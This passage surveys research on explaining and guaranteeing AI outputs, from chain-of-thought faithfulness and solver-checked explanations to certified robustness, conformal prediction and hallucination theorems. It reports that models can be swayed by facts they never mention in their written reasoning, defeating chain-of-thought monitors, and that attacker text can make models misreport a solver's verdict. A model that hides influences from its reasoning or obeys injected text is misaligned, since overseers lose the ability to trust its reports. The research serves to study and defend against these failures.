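A model may need written reasoning to reach an answer but not to use a particular fact. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this by having Qwen3-8B choose among ten thyroid conditions based on a patient's medical record. They kept only cases in which the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1% when it had to answer immediately. They then removed one fact at a time from the record, such as the patient's sex, and had the model reason about each version at least 1,000 times.

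Let p be the rate of correct diagnoses with the fact and q the rate without it. If p is greater than q, the fact must have influenced at least this share of the correct diagnoses:

(p − q) / p

For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the share is at least 20%. In the experiment, it averaged at least 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry called "query on thyroxine". In its reasoning, the model almost never gave either fact as a reason, although it sometimes repeated them from the record.

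Bürger and colleagues then checked whether these facts had affected the answers without changing the written reasoning. They took reasoning that the model had written without the fact and added the fact only at the point where the model had reached its answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore came from changes to the written reasoning, which still didn't mention the facts. The experiments covered models with up to 31 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

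This is compatible with METR's result. A model has to work out a complicated clue, and that work shows in the text, but it can take account of a patient's sex without working anything out. Bürger and colleagues expect written reasoning to reveal an influence if the model needs enough consecutive steps to handle that particular influence. With fewer steps, the influence may or may not appear in the reasoning. Choosing between the two senses of "hobby" probably requires no such steps. A model could therefore write a flawless argument from "a hobby is a falcon" to "yes" without including what made it choose the falcon. The solver's proof leaves this out too.

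### Checking an explanation with a solver

A theorem prover can check whether the reasons in an explanation support its conclusion. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) presents Explanation-Refiner, a system that does this and repairs explanations that fail. In one example, the premise is that a woman is playing the violin, the conclusion is that a woman is playing an instrument, and the explanation is "A violin is an instrument." A language model translates all three into logic and drafts a proof, which the theorem prover Isabelle checks. If a step fails, the model receives the error and revises the explanation, for up to ten rounds.

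The explanations came from three existing datasets. Here are the results with GPT-4:

| Dataset | Sentences per explanation | Valid at first | Valid after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 1 | 36% | 84% |
| QASC | usually 2 | 12% | 55% |
| WorldTree | 1 to 16 | 2% | 37% |

Many of the failures came from errors in the formal notation, so the low initial figures don't mean that nearly all the original explanations were illogical. A later system, described in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025), needed an average of 3.0 rounds per explanation on QASC, compared with 4.31 for Explanation-Refiner.

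A valid explanation can still contain false statements. People who checked the repaired explanations for QASC found false statements in about 2% of them. One was that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is wrong because snakes are tetrapods. A valid explanation with only true statements can also be unfaithful. If a model answers the hobby question by noticing the word "swallow", and a solver then confirms that the answer follows from facts about falcons, the solver has shown that the answer has a good justification but not that the model used it. To make the explanation faithful, the system has to take its answer from the proof. Lyu and colleagues did this in Faithful CoT, where a language model translates the question into a program and the program's output is the answer.

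For official decisions, people may care more about whether the stated reasons are lawful. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a system that checks the explanations California counties give for food assistance decisions. A language model helps turn the regulations into logic, and a solver looks for conflicts between the regulations and the county's explanation. If there is a conflict, the solver returns a minimal conflicting set, which identifies the legal provisions involved. A conflict means the explanation doesn't justify the decision, though the decision may still be right. The check can't detect when a lawful explanation conceals the real reason.

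### Putting a solver's answer into words

In some hybrid systems, a language model tells the user what a solver found. The solver can provide a certificate that another program can check, but the certificate covers only the solver's verdict, not the model's report of it. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, call this the narration gap. They gave five fairly small models correct verdicts on whether logical formulas could be true and asked them to report the results. Under neutral conditions, four models made no mistakes, and Llama 3.1 8B reported the wrong conclusion in 4 of 240 trials. Misleading text from an attacker often made the models report the opposite conclusion, sometimes right after they had stated the verdict correctly. A warning in the prompt reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them.

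Huang and Deng recommend that the program work out the conclusion from the verdict and print it, without leaving this to the model. The model then can't change the "yes" or "no", but it can still misreport the reasons. A model retelling the hobby proof might write, "Yes, because a swallow is a bird." The answer would be right and the statement about swallows true, but the explanation would be unfaithful because the proof didn't use that fact. To let readers catch this, the program could also print the premises that the solver used.

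## Can people follow the explanations?

Printing a solver's premises helps only readers who can understand them. Most people could probably follow the hobby proof, which is short and about a familiar subject, but formulas used in practice are often harder. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers that claimed people could easily interpret formulas about behaviour over time. None reported an experiment in which anyone but the authors tried to interpret the formulas.

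### Checking what a formula allows

Siu and colleagues ran such an experiment with signal temporal logic, a notation for what must be true during a period of time. For example, F[0,20](at flag) means that a robot is at the flag at some time between 0 and 20, and G[0,20](safe) means that it is safe throughout that period.

The 62 participants included members of the public and researchers who work with formal logic. They saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a formula that restricted the blue team's moves. They had to decide whether the formula was valid, meaning that every plan it allowed would win, whether it allowed a losing plan, or whether no plan could satisfy it. Each person judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would score about 33%, and always answering "valid" would score about 50%, because half of the formulas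 were valid.

People tended to answer "valid". They were usually right about valid formulas and usually wrong about formulas that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants found one winning plan and stopped looking, although a single losing plan would have shown that the formula was invalid.

Some cases used the raw formula, some an indented English version and some a decision tree. People preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the only problem. Familiarity with formal methods helped slightly, but people who reported it were as confident when wrong as when right.

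Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also called *STL*, tested whether working through examples would help. Each of their 55 participants judged ten formulas as "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would give 50%. Two groups had to draw plans that obeyed the formula, either three winning plans before answering "valid" or one losing plan before answering "invalid". These groups scored 66% and 67%, and a group that didn't have to draw anything scored 62%, but the differences were not significant. Drawing the plans roughly doubled the time people took. One participant imagined that the robot was trying to get caught, which is a good way to find a losing plan. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show people such cases automatically.

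In both experiments, people had to work out what a formula implied without a solver's help. The results show that this is hard, but they don't show that people would have trouble following a proof. If a formula is invalid, a solver could show them a losing plan.

### Misreading a single formula

People can also misunderstand what a formula means before they start to reason about it. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Little Tricky Logic* using linear temporal logic, which describes a sequence of moments without giving clock times. They began the study after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining the logic in a research talk and the audience didn't notice, even though some of them knew the logic.

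They surveyed students on a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used the logic before. The table illustrates three common misreadings, using a hobby as the example instead of their coloured lights. U stands for "until" and X for "at the next moment".

| Formula | Correct reading | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| circling U catching | The hobby catches something eventually, and circles until then. | It may circle forever and catch nothing. |
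| circling U catching | As above; it may go on circling afterwards. | It must stop circling when it catches something. |
| hungry → X hunting | If the hobby is hungry at the start, it hunts at the next moment. | Whenever it is hungry, it hunts at the next moment. |

In one class of 57 students, half thought that "until" allowed the hobby to circle forever, as did nine of eleven students in a later class. When translating formulas into English, students got 23% to 24% of their answers wrong and researchers got 15% wrong. Writing formulas was harder, and the error rates rose to 47% for students and 28% for researchers.

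Siu and colleagues describe earlier studies of Z, a language for specifying software, in which trained computer scientists sometimes relied on everyday reasoning instead of logic when the formulas mentioned things in the real world. Names such as Falcon may therefore make a proof easier to read but also encourage people to accept a step because it is true of birds, even if it doesn't follow from the premises.

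A good interface can help people avoid the notation. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used one to ask about a simulated car's behaviour. The program expressed their questions in temporal logic, and they could generally choose suitable questions and understand the results. Some confused "behind" with "in front of", and others ignored extra conditions. Their task was easier than the one Siu's participants had, because they asked about particular kinds of behaviour and didn't have to consider everything a formula allowed.

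### Premises without the steps

A minimal set of premises can be hard to understand even if every premise is clear. People who work with ontologies, which are formal descriptions of concepts and their relations, call such a set a justification. Matthew Horridge and colleagues, who studied how difficult ontology users find justifications, discuss an example about films. In simplified form, the premises are:

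- No person is a film.
- Only films have a violence level.
- Anything whose violence levels are all high is R-rated.
- Everything R-rated is a film.

Anything with a violence level is a film, by the second premise. Anything without one trivially meets the condition that all its violence levels are high, so it counts as R-rated and is also a film. Everything is therefore a film, and since no person is a film, there are no people.

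The explanation is hard to follow because the reader has to discover the step "everything is a film". Including that step would make the explanation longer but easier to follow. A minimal set of premises is useful for finding the faulty one, here the premise about R-rated things, but it may not be the best way to explain the conclusion.

### Letting the program do the reasoning

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, tested a program that works out the consequences of cloud access policies and shows people the result. These policies are rules about who may open which files, and the rules can interact in ways that are hard to see. For instance, a broad permission can make several careful restrictions pointless.

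The program calculates an exact pattern for everything a policy allows. For one short policy, this pattern had more than 4,000 characters. A language model then writes a simpler pattern. To compare the two, the program counts the possible file paths, up to a fixed length, that match both patterns and divides by the number that match at least one. If this ratio is too low, the program shows the exact pattern instead.

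The 41 participants were graduate students and current or former software engineers. They answered questions about policies from the code alone, then answered the same questions with the program's summaries:

| Task | Code alone | With summary |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy allows people to open | 61.0% | 100.0% |
| Give an example outside the intended storage area | 70.7% | 85.4% |
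| List access that a revised policy adds | 43.9% | 95.1% |
| List access that a revised policy removes | 39.0% | 92.7% |

The improvement on the second task was not statistically significant. In the last two tasks, the old and new policies looked different but allowed exactly the same things, so the correct answer was that nothing had changed.

Since everyone saw the code first, practice may explain part of the improvement. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that if half the people who were wrong had corrected themselves on a second attempt, the score on the hardest task would have reached only about 70%, so practice is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But the summaries nearly gave people the answers, so the study mainly shows that people can read and use a precise result, not that they could have noticed a wrong one.

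### Which word does not belong?

Research on distributed representations usually asks people about one part of a representation at a time. The standard method is the word intrusion test, which researchers first used in 2009 to evaluate topics that programs had found in collections of documents. This is an item from Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*:

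naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity

The intruder is "identity". The other four words rank highest on one dimension of a set of word vectors. The intruder ranks in the bottom half on that dimension but in the top tenth on some other dimension. If people can find the intruder, the other words presumably have something in common. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

Faruqui and colleagues gave the test to three judges. Subramanian and colleagues used crowd workers and took the majority answer of three people for each question. Both studies compared ordinary word vectors with sparse ones, in which most values are zero:

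| Vectors | Three judges, 2015 | Crowd workers, from GloVe | Crowd workers, from word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57% | 23% | 26% |
| Faruqui's sparse vectors | 71% | 28% | 42% |
| SPINE (sparse) | not tested | 68% | 75% |

The crowd workers did little better than chance on ordinary vectors, which fits the earlier finding that the coordinates of these vectors are almost arbitrary. SPINE's dimensions were much clearer, though all three workers agreed on fewer than half of the questions about them.

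The same kind of sparse vector did much worse in the later study, perhaps because the researchers chose the dimensions differently. Faruqui and colleagues tested the 25 dimensions with the most variation in each set of vectors, while Subramanian and colleagues chose 300 at random. The judges were also different, so only comparisons within a study are reliable.

People can find the intruder without knowing what a dimension means. In the example, "naval" goes with "marine" and "industrial" with "technological", but it isn't obvious what all four share. *Word Equations* (2020) tested vectors whose dimensions have labels, and people did better when they could see the label. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) found that SPINE and another kind of sparse vector, built from a network of words, performed about equally well.

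### Rating the labels of features

Language models can have millions of features, too many for people to test, so researchers often use other language models as judges. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) adapted the intrusion test by showing a language model four texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't.

Other tests score the labels themselves. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), a language model wrote a label for each feature after seeing 40 texts that activated it. The test then measured how well the label predicted where the feature was active in other texts. Labels for transcoder features scored higher than labels for sparse autoencoder features, and they stayed more accurate where the features were only weakly active.

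A label such as "birds of prey" also implies that a feature will respond to falcons in any language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether labels hold across languages, using the same sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian written in both of its alphabets.

People can find problems that these scores miss. In *DECODE* (2026), experts reviewed automatic labels and compared related features. One expert found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label seemed accurate on its own, and the expert saw that the division was arbitrary only by comparing the features. Experts can also be misled. One read the suggested labels before the texts, and the labels influenced their interpretation.

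### Why a good label is not enough

An accurate label describes when a feature is active, but predicting the answer also requires knowing how the feature affects it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) looked for the single feature that best predicted each of many properties. The best feature for predicting whether a historical figure was male was labeled "references to female individuals", which makes sense because its activity counts against the answer "male". Some other useful features had incorrect labels or seemed unrelated to the property.

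In the running example, a feature with the accurate label "bird" could be active for both "A hobby caught a moth" and "A fox caught a swallow". The correct answer to "Did a bird catch something?" is yes for the first sentence and no for the second. A reader who knew only that the feature was active couldn't tell which answer to expect.

Even if the reader knew that the activity came from "hobby", other features would also affect the answer. Suppose the bird feature adds 2 to the score for "yes" and an unlabelled feature subtracts 3. A reader who knew only about the bird feature would wrongly expect the score to rise. Unlike a list of labels, an attribution graph can show some of these contributions.

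### Different tests for different representations

In studies of formal logic, people often have to work out the consequences of formulas, while in studies of vectors they mostly judge whether a group of words or texts makes sense. Scores of 45% on Siu's test and 75% on the intrusion test therefore don't show that vectors are easier to understand than formulas.

If researchers gave people an intrusion test for the symbol Bird, with the words "hobby, swallow, thrush, pigeon, sandwich", nearly everyone would choose "sandwich". This would show that the category is clear, but not that people can follow a proof about it. To run the equivalent of Siu's test on a language model, researchers would show people labelled features and ask whether the model would answer correctly for every text of a certain kind. The labels alone would give people little basis for an answer.

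Some studies measure opinions instead of performance. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students with programming experience rated how well formal specifications helped them understand programs, and they rated automatically generated specifications about as highly as the reference versions. Such ratings can be misleading. Siu's participants preferred English text but did no better with it, and Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found people often performed very poorly with AI explanations even when they reported more understanding and trust.

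Automatic scores have a similar limitation. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, translate proofs and counterexamples into English and check whether another network can reconstruct the facts from the English. Their system passed this check in 90% of 420 test cases. This is good evidence that the English rarely adds false details, but it doesn't show whether an auditor would understand it.

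Direct comparisons of symbolic and distributed explanations for the same language task seem scarce, and none of these experiments made one. Vatsa and colleagues compared two ways of presenting a symbolic policy, and *Word Equations* compared vector dimensions with and without labels. Researchers could make the comparison directly by giving some people the hobby proof and others an attribution graph, then asking both groups what the system would answer if "fox" replaced "hobby".

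## What can each kind of system guarantee?

Someone who can't follow an explanation may still be able to rely on the answer if a guarantee covers it. The standard guarantees for solvers are soundness and completeness. Researchers have proved other guarantees for neural networks, such as that substituting any synonym from a list would not change an output, or that errors stay below a chosen rate.

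### Soundness and completeness

Logicians use two symbols for the relation between a set of premises Γ and a conclusion φ. Γ ⊨ φ means that Γ entails φ, so φ is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. Γ ⊢ φ means that the solver's rules can derive φ from Γ in a finite number of steps. The two properties are:

Soundness: if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ⊨ φ
Completeness: if Γ ⊨ φ, then Γ ⊢ φ

Because of soundness, a user can trust a "yes" as much as the premises. The hobby proof used six premises besides the negated question, so if no bird caught anything, at least one of those six must be false. The user can check them and ignore the solver's reasoning.

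Completeness matters when a system finds no proof. If a complete solver searches every possibility without finding one, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. An incomplete system may have missed a proof that exists, as MonaLog can when a sentence is in the passive voice.

Neither property makes the premises true. If each of the six premises is at least 99% likely to be true, the chance that at least one is false is at most 6%, so the conclusion is at least 94% likely to be true. This holds even if the errors are related. The solver also can't ensure that the premises taken from the text match its meaning.

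### When there is no proof

A complete solver can find any proof by trying all derivations in order of length. If no proof exists, the search may never end. Suppose a program stores the fact that every bird has a parent that is a bird:

∀x (Bird(x) → ∃y (Parent(y,x) ∧ Bird(y)))

Someone then asks whether the hobby is a mammal. A program that draws every possible conclusion will derive that the hobby has a parent that is a bird, that this parent also has a bird parent, and so on forever.

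A better program could notice the repetition. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every first-order formula, whether it is valid, meaning true in all situations. In 1928, according to *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, it still seemed possible that mechanical calculation could answer every mathematical question.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* outlines a short version of the proof. It uses Q, a theory of arithmetic that has finitely many axioms and for which no program can decide which statements follow from them. If Q* is the axioms joined by "and", a statement A follows from Q exactly when Q* → A is a theorem of first-order logic. A program that could decide first-order logic could therefore also decide Q, so no program can decide first-order logic.

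In practice, people give the solver a time limit and treat a timeout as "I don't know". This avoids false answers but leaves some questions unanswered. As Imamura (2026) explains in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, a program that always stops and is never wrong about whether statements of arithmetic are true must answer "I don't know" to some statements that the axioms prove or refute. If it answered "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, its "yes" answers would separate the two groups, and logicians have long known that no program that always stops can do this.

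Imamura's result applies to solvers, language models and hybrids. A program that doesn't have to stop can look for a proof and a refutation at the same time. It will eventually answer every question the axioms settle, but run forever on the others.

Another solution is to use a less expressive language. Description logics, which many ontologies use, define classes and the relations between their members. Most are decidable, so a program can always reach an answer. Even EL, one of the simplest, can express both the taxonomy facts in the hobby proof and the fact about parents. Programs that reason in EL stop because they can use a single stand-in for every bird that is another bird's parent.

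But basic description logics can't define "a bird that catches the same animal as its parent". The definition requires two paths, one from the bird and one from its parent, to end at the same animal. First-order logic does this easily by repeating a variable:

Parent(y,x) ∧ Caught(x,z) ∧ Caught(y,z)

### Contradictions among the stored facts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* shows how any statement B follows from a contradiction. Given the premises A and ¬A:

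1. ¬¬B (assuming ¬B leaves A and ¬A in contradiction, so the rules allow us to reject ¬B)
2. B (from 1, by removing the double negation)

A solver that derives B from A and ¬A is still sound, whatever B is, because no situation makes both premises true and B false. Soundness therefore doesn't help someone whose premises contradict each other.

This is a practical problem for large knowledge bases, which often combine facts from many sources. Suppose two people report seeing the same animal, h, in France at dusk. One records it as a falcon and the other as a bat. The knowledge base also contains the general facts that falcons are birds, bats are mammals, birds and mammals are animals, and no bird is a mammal.

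A common remedy is to consider every repair. A repair is a set of records that is consistent with the general facts and that would become inconsistent if any other record were added. Here there are two, one with the falcon and one with the bat, and both include France. *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (2020) describes three ways to answer questions from them:

| Method | A conclusion must follow from | Conclusions about h |
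|---|---|---|
| IAR | the records that all repairs share | in France |
| AR | every repair | in France, an animal |
| Brave | at least one repair | in France, an animal, a bird, a mammal |

The brave method accepts both "bird" and "mammal", although they can't both be true. AR seems the most natural, but it can be slow. According to *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (2026), deciding whether an answer holds under AR is coNP-complete even for some very simple description logics, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. A program can give priority to repairs that keep records from more reliable sources, but *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2025) notes that this is still intractable.

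These repairs remove individual records but don't change the general facts. If a taxonomy wrongly places falcons under both birds and mammals, as early versions of WordNet did with some concepts, every record of a falcon causes a contradiction. The repairs would delete all those records and leave the error in the taxonomy.

Paraconsistent logics instead change the rules so that a contradiction no longer implies every statement. From the faulty taxonomy, such a logic could still conclude that a falcon is a bird, but also that it isn't. *Queries With Exact Truth Values in Paraconsistent Description Logics* (2024) shows that these logics can give answers that don't follow from any repair.

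### Certificates for word substitutions

A neural network has no list of premises to check, but researchers can sometimes prove that it behaves correctly for a whole set of inputs. Testing every possible text is not feasible because, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains, the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ five-token texts.

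Researchers therefore usually start from one text x and consider only the variants they can make by replacing words with similar ones. If S(x) is the set of these variants, the model f is certifiably robust at x if someone can prove that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x)

Even this set can be enormous. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues calculated that a typical film review in their test had 10³¹ variants. They used interval bound propagation, which calculates a range for each number in the network instead of running the network on every variant. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same method to changed characters as well as synonyms.

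Suppose "hobby" can be replaced with "falcon" or "raptor" in "A hobby caught a moth". The table gives made-up vectors (x₁, x₂) for these words and the output of one layer, which computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. The network answers "yes" to the question about a bird if y₁ + y₂ is greater than 2.

| Word | x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ | y₁ + y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hobby | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| falcon | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
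| raptor | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| range from intervals | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 3 to 5 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 7 |

The lower limit of y₂ is 2 − 2 = 0, because x₂ has a negative weight and the program must subtract its largest value. For a layer with weights W and constants b, the general formulas are:

lower limit of y = W⁺ × (lower limit of x) + W⁻ × (upper limit of x) + b
upper limit of y = W⁺ × (upper limit of x) + W⁻ × (lower limit of x) + b

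W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. The final range starts at 3, which is above 2, so none of the allowed substitutions can change the answer.

If the threshold were 3.5 instead of 2, the program couldn't certify the answer, although all three words would still produce a "yes". The range is too wide because y₁ is smallest when x₂ is 1 and y₂ is smallest when x₂ is 2, and x₂ can't be both. CROWN, a more precise method, writes the bounds as functions of the original inputs, so it would reduce y₁ + y₂ to 2x₁, which ranges from 4 to 6.

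*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes such methods as sound but incomplete. They never certify a false property, but they may fail to certify a true one. A complete verifier splits the inputs into smaller regions until it can decide each one. For ReLU networks, verification is NP-complete, so it can take exponential time.

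Jia and colleagues trained small networks to keep the intervals narrow. These networks labelled 75% of test examples correctly under adversarially chosen substitutions, both for film reviews and for entailment pairs. Networks with ordinary training labelled only 8% of the reviews and 41% of the pairs correctly.

Interval bounds don't work well for deep networks because they widen with each layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found them too loose to use on BERT. Tighter bounds require a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 GB to run CROWN on a network with a single hidden layer of about a billion weights. Transformers are even harder because attention multiplies two uncertain quantities, as *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) points out.

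*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends certificates calculated from a model's weights to pretrained language models about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model. These seem to be the largest pretrained language models certified this way. The certificates cover attention, such as which word a head attends to most across a set of paraphrases, so they don't guarantee what the model will answer.

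Randomized smoothing can handle larger models because it needs only their outputs. A program makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs the model on each one and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a large enough lead, no allowed substitution can change the outcome of the vote. The method needs many runs for each answer, and its guarantee applies to the vote rather than to a single run of the model. *CluCERT* (2025) uses this approach for large language models, with substitutes chosen partly from WordNet. It first removes less informative words, so its guarantee covers the filtered text.

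All these certificates depend on the list of substitutes. A program that chooses words with similar vectors might well allow "pastime" for "hobby", and the answer to the bird question should then change. The certificates also don't cover other rewordings, and for a new text they show that the answer is stable but don't show that it is correct.

A related kind of certificate covers changes to the training data. Suppose researchers divide the data into 50 parts, train a separate model on each, and get 30 "yes" answers and 20 "no". One altered document affects only one model, so it can reduce the lead of 10 by at most 2. The vote is therefore safe against any four altered documents, but the researchers have to train 50 models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains why this doesn't carry over directly to longer answers. Changing one word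 affects all the words after it, and a certificate that treats any different word as a failure would also rule out harmless rewordings. The paper's method instead certifies that altered data can't produce particular harmful outputs.

### Limiting the error rate

Conformal prediction gives a statistical guarantee for any model, however large. It requires a set of calibration cases with known answers and a score for how badly each possible answer fits each case. The score might be 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the answer.

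Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and the user accepts an error rate of 10%. The program sorts the scores of the 99 correct answers and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. For a new question, it returns every answer with a score no higher than the threshold. If the new question resembles the calibration cases, its correct answer's score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

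In general, with n calibration cases and an accepted error rate of α, *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) states the guarantee as

1 − α ≤ P(the returned set contains the correct answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the cases would be just as likely in any other order. The upper limit also requires that no scores be tied. The guarantee doesn't require a good model. For the hobby question, a poor model could meet it by often returning both "yes" and "no".

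A question that needs a long answer has too many possible answers to list. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore divides a model's response into separate claims, estimates the risk that each one is wrong, and deletes those whose risk is above a threshold. If a model writes that a hobby is a falcon, hunts swallows and weighs two kilograms, this method might delete the claim about weight.

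To set the threshold, people first check the claims in the calibration responses. For each response, the program finds how strict the threshold must be for all the remaining claims to be true. It then chooses a threshold strict enough for the required share of responses. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) expresses the standard of truth in logical terms, requiring that a set of true statements entail every remaining claim. The main drawbacks are the work of checking the calibration responses and the loss of some true claims along with the false ones.

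The guarantee also holds only on average. A system could be right 95% of the time about common birds and 70% about rare ones, and still reach 90% overall if a fifth of the questions were about rare birds. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge this problem and warn that the guarantee may fail if the questions change drastically after calibration.

Changes to the model's settings can also break the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models at different levels of quantization (storing weights less precisely to save memory) and different temperatures (which control how random the word choice is). Calibrating with one setting and using another could make the system substantially less reliable than its calibration suggested. A company that compresses a model should therefore calibrate it again.

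### Proofs based on a model's mechanism

If researchers understand how a network works, they may be able to prove how accurate it is without running it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) does this for 151 one-layer transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has about 8,300 parameters.

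The mechanism is simple. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to. The order of the four numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues wrote programs that use these facts to calculate a minimum accuracy from a model's weights, and proved that the result can never exceed the true accuracy. These are three of their 102 methods:

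| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Treat attention and copying separately, and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | about 34 million |
| Use more of the mechanism to simplify the calculation | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The shorter proofs give lower guarantees because the explanation is imperfect, and the proof must assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. Such proofs are therefore a demanding test of an explanation, since a vague or wrong one won't produce a useful guarantee.

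The method hasn't yet worked for a whole language model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tried to automate it with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features for many layers. The language model had 33 million parameters and wrote simple stories. The paper obtained informative bounds within individual layers but not for the whole model, because errors build up:

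error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error in the layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the limit on the total error is 0.1 after the first layer, then 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 after the next three. The actual errors may partly cancel out, but we can't assume that in the proof without knowing why they would.

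The proofs also take human effort, since people have to work out the mechanism and turn it into a proof, unless a tool such as the crosscoder can do this for them. They guarantee average accuracy over a specified set of inputs, but not that any particular answer is right. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits that provably agree with the full network throughout a range of inputs, but its experiments cover only vision models.

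### Why language models produce false statements

Other theorems set a minimum error rate for language models. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved one for models that have only learned to predict text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) extended the theorem to include questions and the answer "I don't know".

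The argument compares generating true statements with recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random plausible falsehoods. A program classifies a statement as true if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods and |V| the number of valid statements. Then

model's error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

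A model that can't tell a person's real birthday from the 364 other dates will therefore often state a wrong one. The number δ measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's statements have probabilities above the threshold and how often statements in the training distribution do. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary training to predict text tends to make δ small. They assume the training text contains no errors, so false statements in the data don't cause the model's errors.

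For arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn, the minimum depends on how many facts occur only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays do, the model should get roughly 20% or more of the birthdays wrong. The full theorem holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the data, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. With s = 0.2, m = 364 and N = 100 million, the minimum is about 18% minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.9, so the theorem gives no information. It also gives no information for yes/no questions, such as the one about the hobby, because m is 1.

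A language model can avoid making false statements despite these results. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system with a database of answers and a calculator can avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would have a large δ, which is possible because later training can make a model less calibrated in this sense. Like a sound solver with very little knowledge, it would give no wrong answers but leave most questions unanswered.

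Developers have had little incentive to make models abstain, because most tests count "I don't know" as a wrong answer. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining earns 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% when L is 3.

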